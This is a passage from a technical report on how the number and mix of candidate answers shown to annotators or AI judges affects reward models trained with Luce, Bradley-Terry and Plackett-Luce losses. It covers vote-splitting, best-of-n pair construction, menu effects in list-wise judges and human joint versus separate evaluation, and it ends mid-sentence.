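Annotators who see several answers can pick the best, pick the best and the worst, or rank them all. Picking only the best takes the least work, and people also do it outside annotation. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer service worker, and the worker's choice then becomes training data. A full ranking contains more information, but *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it burdens annotators more. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite advice to compare no more than seven options.

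If an annotator picks answer $y$ from menu $A$, the loss under Luce's rule is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pick}}=-\log\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{r(j)}}.$$

For a full ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_n$, the Plackett-Luce loss adds up one such term for each round of choice, removing the top answer each time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

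Developers still use this loss. For instance, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies it to rankings of chatbot answers, describing each answer by how it relates to a rubric.

The alternative is to split each record into pairs and use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A ranking of $n$ answers gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For InstructGPT in 2022, annotators ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. A single pick gives $n-1$ pairs because the chosen answer beats each of the others, as *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) explains. Some developers keep only one pair per menu, matching the best answer with either the worst or another chosen at random.

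If Luce's rule holds, a developer with enough data gets the same scores from whole rankings as from the same rankings split into pairs. Otherwise, the two sets of scores can differ and can rank the answers differently.

### How the more popular answer gets the lower score

Xu and colleagues show the problem with a menu of three. Suppose that 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, and nobody cares which long answer they get. If the menu has two long answers and one short one, the majority splits its votes. Each long answer gets 30% and the short one gets 40%. The loss is lowest when the predicted shares match these:

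$$\frac{e^{r_{\text{long}}}}{2e^{r_{\text{long}}}+e^{r_{\text{short}}}}=0.3,\qquad \frac{e^{r_{\text{short}}}}{2e^{r_{\text{long}}}+e^{r_{\text{short}}}}=0.4.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $r_{\text{short}}-r_{\text{long}}=\log(4/3)=0.29$, so the short answer gets the higher score. But if the menu held only these two answers, the long one would win 60:40, and the same training would score it 0.41 higher than the short one.

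In practice, the mix of answers varies from menu to menu because a language model writes them. Suppose each answer is of the majority's preferred type with probability $\zeta$, independently of the others. Xu and colleagues prove that for menus of three or more, with unlimited data, the minority's type gets the higher score if the majority makes up less than this fraction of people:

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{n}}{1-\zeta^{n}-(1-\zeta)^{n}}.$$

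$F$ is the average proportion of majority-type answers on menus that contain both types. If every answer had the same score, Luce's rule would predict that people choose each type in proportion to how many answers of that type are on the menu. When people choose the majority's type less often than that, training lowers that type's score. The table shows the result for a language model that writes the majority's type 80% of the time.

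| Answers on the menu | Support the majority's type needs | Result with 60% support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Majority's type scores higher |
| 3 | 60% | Equal scores |
| 4 | 66% | Minority's type scores higher |
| 9 | 77% | Minority's type scores higher |

A language model that already writes mostly popular answers therefore makes the problem worse. If it wrote both types equally often, the required support would be 50% on menus of every size.

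Xu and colleagues also prove that a chatbot trained on these scores writes only the minority's type of answer once there is enough data. They prove the same for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. This extreme result depends partly on their setup. The weight on reward grows with the amount of data while the penalty for departing from the original chatbot stays fixed, so even a small difference in scores eventually outweighs the penalty.

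Best-of-n sampling is similarly all-or-nothing, because it returns only the highest-scoring candidate. If 20% of the language model's answers are of the type the minority prefers, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates is of that type is 97%. If the reward model reversed the order and scored that type above the majority's, best-of-n sampling would return one of those candidates.

In the example, people are completely indifferent between the long answers, so the near-copies are as close as possible. A nested logit shows what happens when they are less similar. With $k$ long answers and one short one, each long answer's share is $1.5\,k^{\lambda-1}$ times the short one's. Bakshi and colleagues analysed votes between versions of one model, and those votes imply a $\lambda$ of 0.73. At that value, the short answer would get the higher score only against five or more long ones. With three,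 each long answer would still lead, though by 53:47 instead of 60:40. Answers that one model writes to one prompt may be more alike than a $\lambda$ of 0.73 implies, but nobody has measured $\lambda$ for them reliably.

A related failure can occur even when all the data are pairs. Inclusive learning, a method meant to make a chatbot reflect the range of people's preferences, scores each message by the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and the chatbot can express the first in 10 ways and the second in 100. To match these preferences, each wording of the first must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first idea then makes up only 15/115, or 13%, of what the chatbot writes. If each idea had 10 wordings, the first idea's share would be 60%. Because long messages have more possible wordings, Xu and colleagues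 expect this method to favour long answers. They prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration.

### One short answer and three long ones

Xu and colleagues also tested this with a real reward model, using the Oppenheimer question. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. The researchers collected 200 answers from each and built two training sets of 800 menus. In one set, every menu had one answer from each model. In the other, every menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

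GPT-4 also acted as the annotators. The researchers told it to look for an informative answer in 70% of the choices and a concise one in the other 30%. On menus of both sizes, about 70% of the answers it chose were written by GPT-4. The researchers then trained a reward model based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small language model from Google, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

After training on pairs, the reward model agreed with the simulated annotator about 70% of the time and nearly always scored GPT-4's answer higher. After training on menus of four answers, it agreed less than 50% of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

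A reward model that had learned the 70:30 split from pairs would predict that the short answer gets 12.5% of choices from a menu of four. The short answer actually got about 30%, and the three long answers got about 23% each. A model trained to match those shares has to rank the short answer first.

The experiment confirms that the failure can affect a neural reward model, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results. The instructions to the simulated annotators created two sharply different tastes, and every larger menu had the same three-to-one imbalance. Human annotators may care more than the simulated ones did about the differences between three long answers.

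### Picks, rankings and pairs give different scores

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting choices from larger menus into pairs might be more robust, though they warn that this could have other flaws. In their example, splitting doesn't help when people pick only one answer. If someone picks a long answer, the resulting pairs show that it beat the short answer and the other long ones, but not that the person would also have preferred any of the other long answers to the short one.

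The table shows this calculation for a menu of three long answers and one short one. As before, 60% of people prefer long answers, and people rank equally good answers at random.

| What annotators record | How developers train | Implied vote, long against short | Support long answers need to score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Luce's rule | 33:67 | 75% |
| Best | Split into three pairs | 33:67 | 75% |
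| Best | One pair, with a random other answer | 33:67 | 75% |
| Best and worst | One pair | 60:40 | 50% |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 71:29 | 41% |
| Full ranking | Split into six pairs | 60:40 | 50% |

The Plackett-Luce loss errs in the opposite direction from the pick-one loss, giving the single short answer too low a score. The short answer loses three rounds when someone who prefers long answers ranks it last, but wins only one when someone who prefers short answers ranks it first. The long answers would therefore score higher with only 41% support. Splitting the full ranking into pairs avoids both errors because every person contributes the same number of comparisons between long and short answers.

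Pairing the best answer with the worst also works here, but it can miss answers in the middle. If everyone ranks the medium answer second of three, as in the earlier example, that answer never appears in a pair, and its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes from other answers.

### Pairs built from best-of-n samples

A common way to build training data is to pair the best of $n$ answers with another from the same menu. The judge that picks the best answer is often another AI model. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. They assume that the answers have a single true ranking and that the judge always finds the best one, which excludes differences in taste and menu effects.

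They start with a simplified version, in which the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the language model instead of one of the $n$. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that $y$ is the chosen answer and $b(y)$ the probability that it is the rejected one. If a pair contains $y$ and $z$, the odds that $y$ was the chosen answer are

$$\frac{a(y)\,b(z)}{a(z)\,b(y)}.$$

A Bradley-Terry model matches these odds exactly if each answer's score is $\log\big(a(y)/b(y)\big)$. As the previous section explained, the best of $n$ answers falls at quantile $u$ with density $n\,u^{n-1}$, while a fresh sample is equally likely to fall anywhere. When no single answer is very likely, the learned score is therefore

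$$r(y)=(n-1)\log u(y)+\text{constant}.$$

These scores put the answers in the right order, which is all that best-of-n sampling needs. But the gaps between the scores depend on $n$ and on what else the language model tends to write. For example, the scores imply that an answer at the 90th percentile would win 64% of votes against one at the median if $n$ is 2, 85% if $n$ is 4, and more than 99.9% if $n$ is 16. The two answers are the same in each case, so the gap can't measure how much better people think one is.

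Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, also show that when some preferences are close to 0% or 100%, small changes in those preferences can greatly change a model's other predictions. For example, if A and C each beat B 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a tie between A and C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, the model predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time.

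### Why Bradley-Terry works better as n grows

In real best-of-n data, the rejected answer comes from the same menu as the chosen one, so it is always worse. If $y$ is better than $z$, then $y$ wins every time the two appear together. The log-odds are therefore infinite, so no finite scores can match them. Training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, so the final scores depend on what limits the reward model.

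But the real data become more like the simplified version as $n$ grows. In the simplified version, a fresh sample beats the best of $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 33% for two answers and 6% for 16. The real data contain no such reversals, and they become rare in the simplified version as $n$ grows. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the difference between the two sets of learned gaps shrinks at least as fast as $1/(n-1)$. When the rejected answer is the worst on the menu, the corresponding difference shrinks exponentially.

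### What a larger n gains and loses

A larger $n$ has two opposite effects on how quickly a reward model learns. It widens the gaps between scores, which Pukdee and colleagues call margins, so a small error is less likely to put two answers in the wrong order. But it also reduces connectivity, their measure of how well the training pairs cover the comparisons the reward model will later make. The chosen answer is nearly always close to the top, so pairs of mediocre answers almost disappear. The table shows how often both answers in a pair come from the same part of the range.

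| How developers build the pair | Both in the top tenth | Both in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 1% | 25% |
| Best of 16 and a random other | 5% | 0.002% |
| Best and worst of 16 | Practically never | 0.002% |

For best-of-n selection, comparisons between highly ranked answers matter most. Pairing the best answer with a random one provides more of these comparisons as $n$ grows, while pairing it with the worst provides almost none. However, pairing it with the worst is safer when tastes differ, as the example with long and short answers showed.

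In simulations with invented rewards, Pukdee and colleagues found that larger menus helped when there were few pairs and hurt when there were many. With 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher with menus of two than with menus of eight. They also tested real text, using prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and a Skywork reward model as the judge. Larger menus again helped when pairs were scarce. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs from menus of 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs from menus of two. The larger menus required a quarter as many judgements but twice as many generated answers.

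In the tests with real text, training on smaller menus eventually worked as well as training on larger ones, but never better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less in these tests because the test pairs didn't cover all possible answers equally. They advise using larger menus when judgements are expensive and smaller ones when judgements are cheap.

The mix of answers on the menu also matters. Under their model, the gap between two answers is wider when more of the language model's other answers fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy most, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. The researchers think the low-scoring answers helped separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

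### Is it better to keep rankings whole?

If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, learning from whole rankings is better in theory than splitting them into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods reach the right scores with enough data, but that scores learned from whole rankings vary less from sample to sample when the dataset is large. Splitting treats the pairs from one ranking as independent, although they share answers and come from the same annotator.

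Longer rankings should also help. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) give what they believe is the first proof of this in preference-based reinforcement learning. After $T$ rankings of $K$ answers, their upper bound on the gap between the system's choices and the best ones is proportional to $1/\sqrt{TK}$, so going from pairs to rankings of eight halves the bound. Earlier bounds stayed the same or got worse as rankings grew longer. The proof assumes that an algorithm picks the answers it is most uncertain about. It covers both methods of training, and in their experiments, splitting rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results.

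*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) warns that the benefit of longer rankings may be an artefact of the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose an annotator ranks two copies of answer A and two copies of answer B, and the model gives all four the same score. The model then predicts that the copies of A and B will be interleaved two thirds of the time, as if the annotator judged each copy afresh. A real person who prefers A would put both copies of A first, so the second copy would add no information about how A compares with B. Counting the pairs in a list with many near-copies therefore greatly overstates how much a reward model can learn from it.

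The closest test of the two methods comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing a task. The researchers trained reward models on these rankings, either whole or split into pairs, and then used the reward models to train the robot. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, averaged over five runs, with the result for whole rankings first.

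| Images in each judgement | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (whole / split) | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 (whole / split) | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 (whole / split) | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |
| 2 (ordinary pairs) | 89% | 39% | 38% |

Splitting did better than whole rankings in six of the nine comparisons and worse in three. The largest difference, for pressing a button with five images, was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.045 before correction, 0.405 after). The longer rankings had no clear advantage over ordinary pairs, although each method used four judgements per round and a ranking of five images contains ten pairs. With only five runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

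The variety of the images may matter more than the loss. In a smaller test with one ranking of three images per round, the robot opened the drawer 27% of the time when the images were random and 93% when they showed different stages of the task. Each figure comes from three runs, but the result fits the point about near-copies.

Results for text are also close. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B on lists of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They compared DPO with whole rankings to DPO with pairs. On one measure of how well the results matched the community's preferences, whole rankings scored 0.257 and pairs 0.250. On another, pairs scored 0.813 and whole rankings 0.807. These figures don't support a general advantage for rankings, although Yang and colleagues conclude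 that rankings are better.

The evidence therefore gives developers little reason to prefer the Plackett-Luce loss to splitting full rankings into pairs. Splitting is also less sensitive to near-copies, at least in the example with long and short answers. But it can't remove a menu effect, because the other answers may still have influenced the preference recorded in each pair.

The best argument for larger menus is that they reveal which preferences occur together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that choices from three answers can identify correlations that separate pairwise votes can't. But developers can learn those correlations only with a model that can represent them, such as the correlated probit. The Plackett-Luce loss gives each answer one score and assumes independent noise, while splitting rankings into pairs discards the link between one person's judgements. Developers who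 train on pairs could still store the original menus and rankings so that anyone with the data can fit a correlated model later. Menus of deliberately different answers, like those in Community Alignment, should also reduce vote-splitting between near-copies when annotators pick only the best answer.

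## Do AI judges that read all the candidates together show menu effects?

Several of these judges do show menu effects. When researchers add an option to the list, the relative odds of the other options change, even if the AI almost never picks the new one. The shifts in recent tests look more like similarity effects than attraction effects, and they usually don't change the winner. Most of the evidence comes from tasks such as labelling customers' messages, and only a little comes from comparing chatbot answers.

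### Why reading the whole list matters

A pointwise judge obeys IIA by construction, because it scores each answer without seeing the others. A list-wise judge reads the prompt and all the candidates as one text. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show what this allows. A language model that has to name an option gives each label a score, and its log-odds between A and B on list $C$ are

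$$\log\frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(B\mid C)}=\frac{u_A(C)-u_B(C)}{\tau},$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. On any single list this is Luce's rule. But the list is part of the input, so adding an option can change both scores. IIA holds only if the difference between them stays the same, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that.

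Pointwise rerankers score each candidate separately, while list-wise rerankers read the candidates together. *Re³Rank* (2026) notes that pointwise rerankers can't use the other candidates as context, and that list-wise ones can but need longer inputs. When developers train a chatbot on the verdicts of an AI judge that reads several answers at once, an answer's reward may depend on the other answers the chatbot wrote for that prompt.

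### Adding one option to Jev's list

Jev is a commercial decision model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns only a probability for each option. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports 299,463 calls to Jev, with hypotheses and analysis rules fixed in advance. Jev labeled messages to a bank, requests with 150 possible purposes, and news stories. For each text, the researchers picked the right label and the wrong label that Jev rated most likely, and asked Jev to choose between them. They then added a third label and measured how much the log-odds between the first two changed.

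The researchers report the shifts in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A shift of 0.20 nats multiplies the odds by $e^{0.20}$, or 1.22, which turns an even split into 55:45. A shift of 0.52 nats turns an even split into 63:37. Jev's probabilities also vary a little between identical calls, so the researchers ran every list twice and subtracted this random variation. They measured the shifts only on texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5%, about a quarter of the total.

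| Added option | Typical shift, either direction (nats) | Average shift towards the right label | Top choice changes (bank messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

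(The last column covers all the bank messages. Repeating an identical call changed the top choice 1% of the time.)

The first row is the most surprising because the odds between the two labels moved even though Jev gave the unrelated topic at most 0.1% of the probability. The researchers leave a test of regularity to future work, but their figures imply that regularity fails on some texts. If two labels keep 99.9% of the probability between them and go from 50:50 to 55:45, one of them has gained almost 5 points, which no model with fixed values can produce. The gains went to the right label on some texts and the wrong one on others, so they nearly cancel on average.

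The direction of the effect was clearer for the similar labels. Adding a label that resembled the wrong one lowered the wrong label's probability, which helped the right label. An attraction effect would have raised the wrong label's probability instead. But the added labels were chosen for their similarity and weren't designed to be worse than the label they resembled, so this result doesn't rule out an attraction effect from a padded answer with an obvious mistake.

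### Does Jev treat a paraphrase as a new option?

The last row of the table is a test with near-copies, for which Luce's rule and Tversky's elimination by aspects make different predictions.

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

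With Jev, the right label keeps nearly all its probability, which is close to the second prediction. But the paraphrase gets only about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, whereas elimination by aspects predicts half.

This makes the probabilities more sensible than Luce's rule would, but it can make the choice worse by splitting support between similar answers. Here the paraphrase copied the wrong label, so splitting that label's support could only help. In best-of-n sampling, a near-copy of the best answer could take enough support from it to move it out of first place. The average shift in this test would erase a lead of up to about 59:41.

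### Longer lists

The shifts grow as the list gets longer. The table shows the results when the researchers added either unrelated labels or others from the same set to the original two.

| Options on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift, unrelated padding (nats) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Typical shift, related padding (nats) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unrelated padding | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
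| Accuracy, related padding | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

A shift of 1 nat turns an even split into 73:27. Accuracy falls much less than this might suggest, because it is measured over all the texts, and Jev has a clear favourite on most of them.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed almost all of the dependence. Added options then moved the odds by less than 0.02 nats. But picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% from the list. The questions could all go in one call, because Jev's answer to one hardly affected its answers to the others.

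Two smaller models show the same trade-off. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, shifted by 0.01 to 0.03 nats when the researchers added one option. On the closest texts, it was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options (74.7% versus 72.9%), but less accurate with 255 options, including unrelated padding (57.8% versus 62.7%). A version of Qwen 3.5 that read the options in an ordinary prompt was far less stable than either, shifting by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

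In *Rigel-Ladon* (November 2026), Khan, Tiwari and R repeated the test on Laya, an open decision model whose last layers let the options' internal representations influence one another. They kept the right option and one rival fixed while lengthening the list. Each time the list doubled, the gap between their scores grew by 0.24 to 2.07 nats in favour of the right option. The highest figures come from a fine-tuned version that divides its scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, so its reported log-odds moved by only 0.16 to 0.41 nats.

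Khan and colleagues also tested whether pairwise answers predict the winner from a long list. They compared the right option with each rival separately, and predicted that it would win on the full list only if it won every comparison. With 12 or 24 options, the predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the actual accuracy. The same answers predicted the right option's probability badly, with an average error of 9 to 23 points.

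Although overall accuracy matched, the right option had won all its pairs in 22% to 38% of Laya's mistakes on the full list. Menu effects may explain some of these mistakes, but so may the order of the options, since reshuffling the same list changed 2% to 19% of Laya's answers. The texts were also synthetic, and another AI model had labelled them.

### Irrelevant investments

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA on choices that depend on preference. In June 2026 they had 12 language models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. If $D$ is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, the IIA score is

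$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}.$$

A score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, and half the models scored about 0.5 or less. In a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means a shift of 1.1 nats, enough to turn an even split into 75:25.

Buchanan and Foster describe IIA as the weakest of the six rationality axioms they tested. The models did much better at preferring plainly superior portfolios, avoiding cycles and responding smoothly to small changes. But 11 of the 12 models scored even lower on reflexivity, which requires treating two identical portfolios equally. Most models strongly preferred one of the two because of its position. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this sensitivity to position also makes the odds between portfolios unstable when the menu grows. But their IIA test averaged over positions, and the correlation between IIA and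 reflexivity scores across the 12 models is only about 0.24.

The IIA score also partly measures how decisive a model is. Gemma 4's log-odds respond almost 40 times as strongly as Llama 3.1 8B's to the same difference between portfolios, so a change of the same relative size shifts them much more. A large shift may also make no practical difference. If a model prefers one portfolio 99:1, a shift of 2 nats against that portfolio still leaves it preferred 93:7. Buchanan and Foster found that the preference order was fairly stable, and that the instability mattered only when a model was nearly indifferent.

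This isn't a test of the attraction effect, because both original portfolios were better than the added one. The score also doesn't measure the direction of the shift.

### Earlier experiments with decoys

Two older studies did use proper decoys. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked language models to choose between products with a price and a quality rating, as in the original experiments on people. They compared basic models with versions trained to follow instructions, and concluded that this training introduces or strengthens human-like biases. Their decoy results are too mixed to support that conclusion for decoys. The table shows how much a decoy changed how often the instruction-trained models chose the target.

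| Model | Target is the dearer product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | −13 points | −8 points |
| text-davinci-003 | −2 points | +8 points |
| Flan-T5 | −18 points | +20 points |
| Mistral-Instruct | +24 points | −3 points |

Only three of the eight changes are in the direction of an attraction effect. Flan-T5's pattern could mean that the decoy pushed it towards the cheaper product, whichever product was the target.

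The results from hiring are more consistent. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates. One nurse had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and another had six and three. The decoy had two years of decision-making and five of patient care, which was less than the first nurse on both counts but more patient care than the second.

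Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order of the candidates and found that the decoy raised the target's chance of selection, a violation of regularity, in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, GPT-4 showed an effect only when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the bias. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring candidates with the most balanced qualifications.

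Candidates worse than both of the others had little influence in this experiment, whereas similar options clearly changed the odds between portfolios. The studies' different measures may explain part of this contrast. Valkanova and Yordanov looked at probabilities, which can barely change when a model is already confident.

No one appears to have published a repeat of either decoy experiment on the leading models of 2026. The results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that an AI can have an attraction effect, but they are weak evidence about current judges. Both studies also used numbers or simple grades, the conditions in which people show the effect most reliably.

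### Order effects and other biases

An order effect is a change in the verdict when the same options are reordered. It can look like a menu effect, because adding an option may also change the positions of the others. To separate the two, a test has to average over the possible orders, as the Jev test did. In that test, a label similar to the wrong one shifted the odds by 0.18 nats when it came first and by 0.10 when it came last, so position changed the size of the effect but didn't create it.

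The strength of order effects depends on the model and the task. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had eight decision models, including Jev, judge pairs of answers. All eight changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the 2026 language models in the study changed hardly any. Jev had shown almost no preference for the first option when it chose between labels.

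Judges can also favour irrelevant features. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. This bias is serious, but it isn't a menu effect, because a judge that always gives the same bonus to long or cheerful answers can still satisfy IIA.

Comparing two answers directly can strengthen such biases. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers and on pairs where the worse answer looked impressive but didn't follow the instructions. On the ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini agreed with people 67% of the time when it compared the answers directly and 62% when it scored them separately. On the deceptive pairs, direct comparison reduced its accuracy from 78% to 68%. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judge had accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses.

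An AI judge can therefore judge an answer differently alone than beside another, but these pairs can't show whether adding a third answer would change the judgment.

### Is it better to judge answers separately or together?

Research on reranking search results doesn't settle the question. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reviews work showing that writing out the reasons for a judgement generally helps list-wise rerankers but makes pointwise ones less accurate. One study it cites also found that such reasoning made list-wise results more variable and less reliable on unfamiliar material. A list-wise judge may therefore gain useful information from the other candidates but still be less reliable on a new task.

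*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of judging answers when training chatbots. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote a group of answers, and Qwen3-32B judged them separately, all together or in pairs. The table shows how the trained chatbots scored on two benchmarks.

| Judging method | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-14B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B | WritingBench, Qwen3-14B | WritingBench, Qwen3-8B |
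|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | 49.2 | 7.95 | 7.65 |
| Separately | 48.4 | 50.2 | 8.12 | 7.86 |
| All together | 49.4 | 50.8 | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| In pairs | 51.6 | 51.9 | 8.44 | 8.39 |

Judging all the answers together did slightly better than judging them separately, and judging pairs did better than either. The differences on Arena-Hard were small compared with the reported uncertainty of about 1 point, and the three methods ranked differently on some other measures.

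Judging candidates in pairs also has a problem, because the preferences can form cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A). On menus of four, Liu and colleagues found at least one cycle in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. They attribute the cycles mainly to random error, and improved the results further by discarding the comparisons that caused the cycles.

Rewards based on pairwise judging can also depend on the menu. A common reward is an answer's win rate against the others in its group. This is a Borda count, so adding an answer can reverse the order of two others, as in the example with red, blue and green. To avoid this, a developer has to score each answer separately, which may reduce accuracy.

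### Do AI menu effects match human ones?

The most direct comparison suggests that AI judges don't show menu effects. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people using their answers to more than 500 questions. In one experiment, 501 people and their twins chose from the same menus of printers, televisions or phone plans. Each chose once from two options, once with a decoy added, and once with a third option that put the target in the middle.

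The people showed an attraction effect (p = 0.01), but the twins showed no significant effect (p = 0.10), and their estimate was in the opposite direction. The people showed no clear compromise effect overall, though those who took longer to choose did. The twins showed a significant reverse compromise effect, choosing the target less often when it was in the middle. They also chose the target far more often than the people did on all the menus, which left less room for a decoy to increase that rate.

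The twins correctly predicted 58% of people's choices from two options, 59% with a decoy and 55% with a compromise option. All three beat random guessing, but Peng and colleagues didn't compare them with always guessing the most popular option. If most people prefer the target, a twin that nearly always picks it will often be right, even if it doesn't represent the tastes of the person it is meant to simulate.

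An AI can react in the same direction as people but much more or less strongly. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), order, ratings, prices and nudges changed people's shopping choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, but changed the choices of some of the 17 language models by more than 90. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models, like people, chose premium products more often when the purchase was a treat. Paying with a gift card had only a small effect on the models, although similar changes affect people substantially. These experiments varied the cues around a choice rather than the menu, so they are only indirect evidence of menu effects.

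For chatbot answers, the nearest comparison comes from Bakshi and colleagues. Averaged over all prompts, their AI judges shifted slightly towards an unrelated model when the menu included two related ones. People in PRISM may have done the same when the menu included two versions of one model, but that result is too uncertain to show a match, and the menus were different. The researchers who tested Jev list a comparison with people on identical menus as future work. Until someone runs such a comparison with free-text answers, a list-wise judge's choice is weak evidence of what people would choose from the same list.

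## Which human choice should best-of-n selection try to predict?

A best-of-n system that returns one answer should usually try to predict how well that answer will serve a user who never sees the rejected candidates. Votes between pairs and choices from the full menu only approximate this, since a preference that appears only when people see answers side by side may not matter to that user.

### Three possible targets

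Best-of-n selection could aim for the answer most people would pick from the full menu, the answer that wins its pairwise votes, or the answer people like best when they see it alone. These targets can differ even if nobody's preferences depend on the menu. In the invented example below, 100 people score each of three answers out of 10, and anyone who sees several answers picks the one they scored highest.

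| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 46 people | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Rating from 44 people | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Rating from 10 people | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Share of choices from all three | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Average pairwise win rate | 48.5% | 55% | 46.5% |
| Average rating | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

People choose the short answer most often from the full menu. The medium answer beats each of the others in a pair, so a reward model trained on pairs would give it the highest score. The long answer has the highest average rating because the people who like it rate it very highly, although averaging treats one person's 7 as equal to another's.

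Luce's rule can't predict how satisfied people are with an answer they see alone. When there is only one answer on the menu, the rule gives it a 100% chance of being chosen, however bad it is. Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point, so a high score means only that an answer is better than others.

### Seeing options together or alone

People can also rank two options differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. Psychologists call this joint and separate evaluation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. In another experiment, 202 students priced CD players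 that differed in how many discs they held and how much they distorted the sound. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

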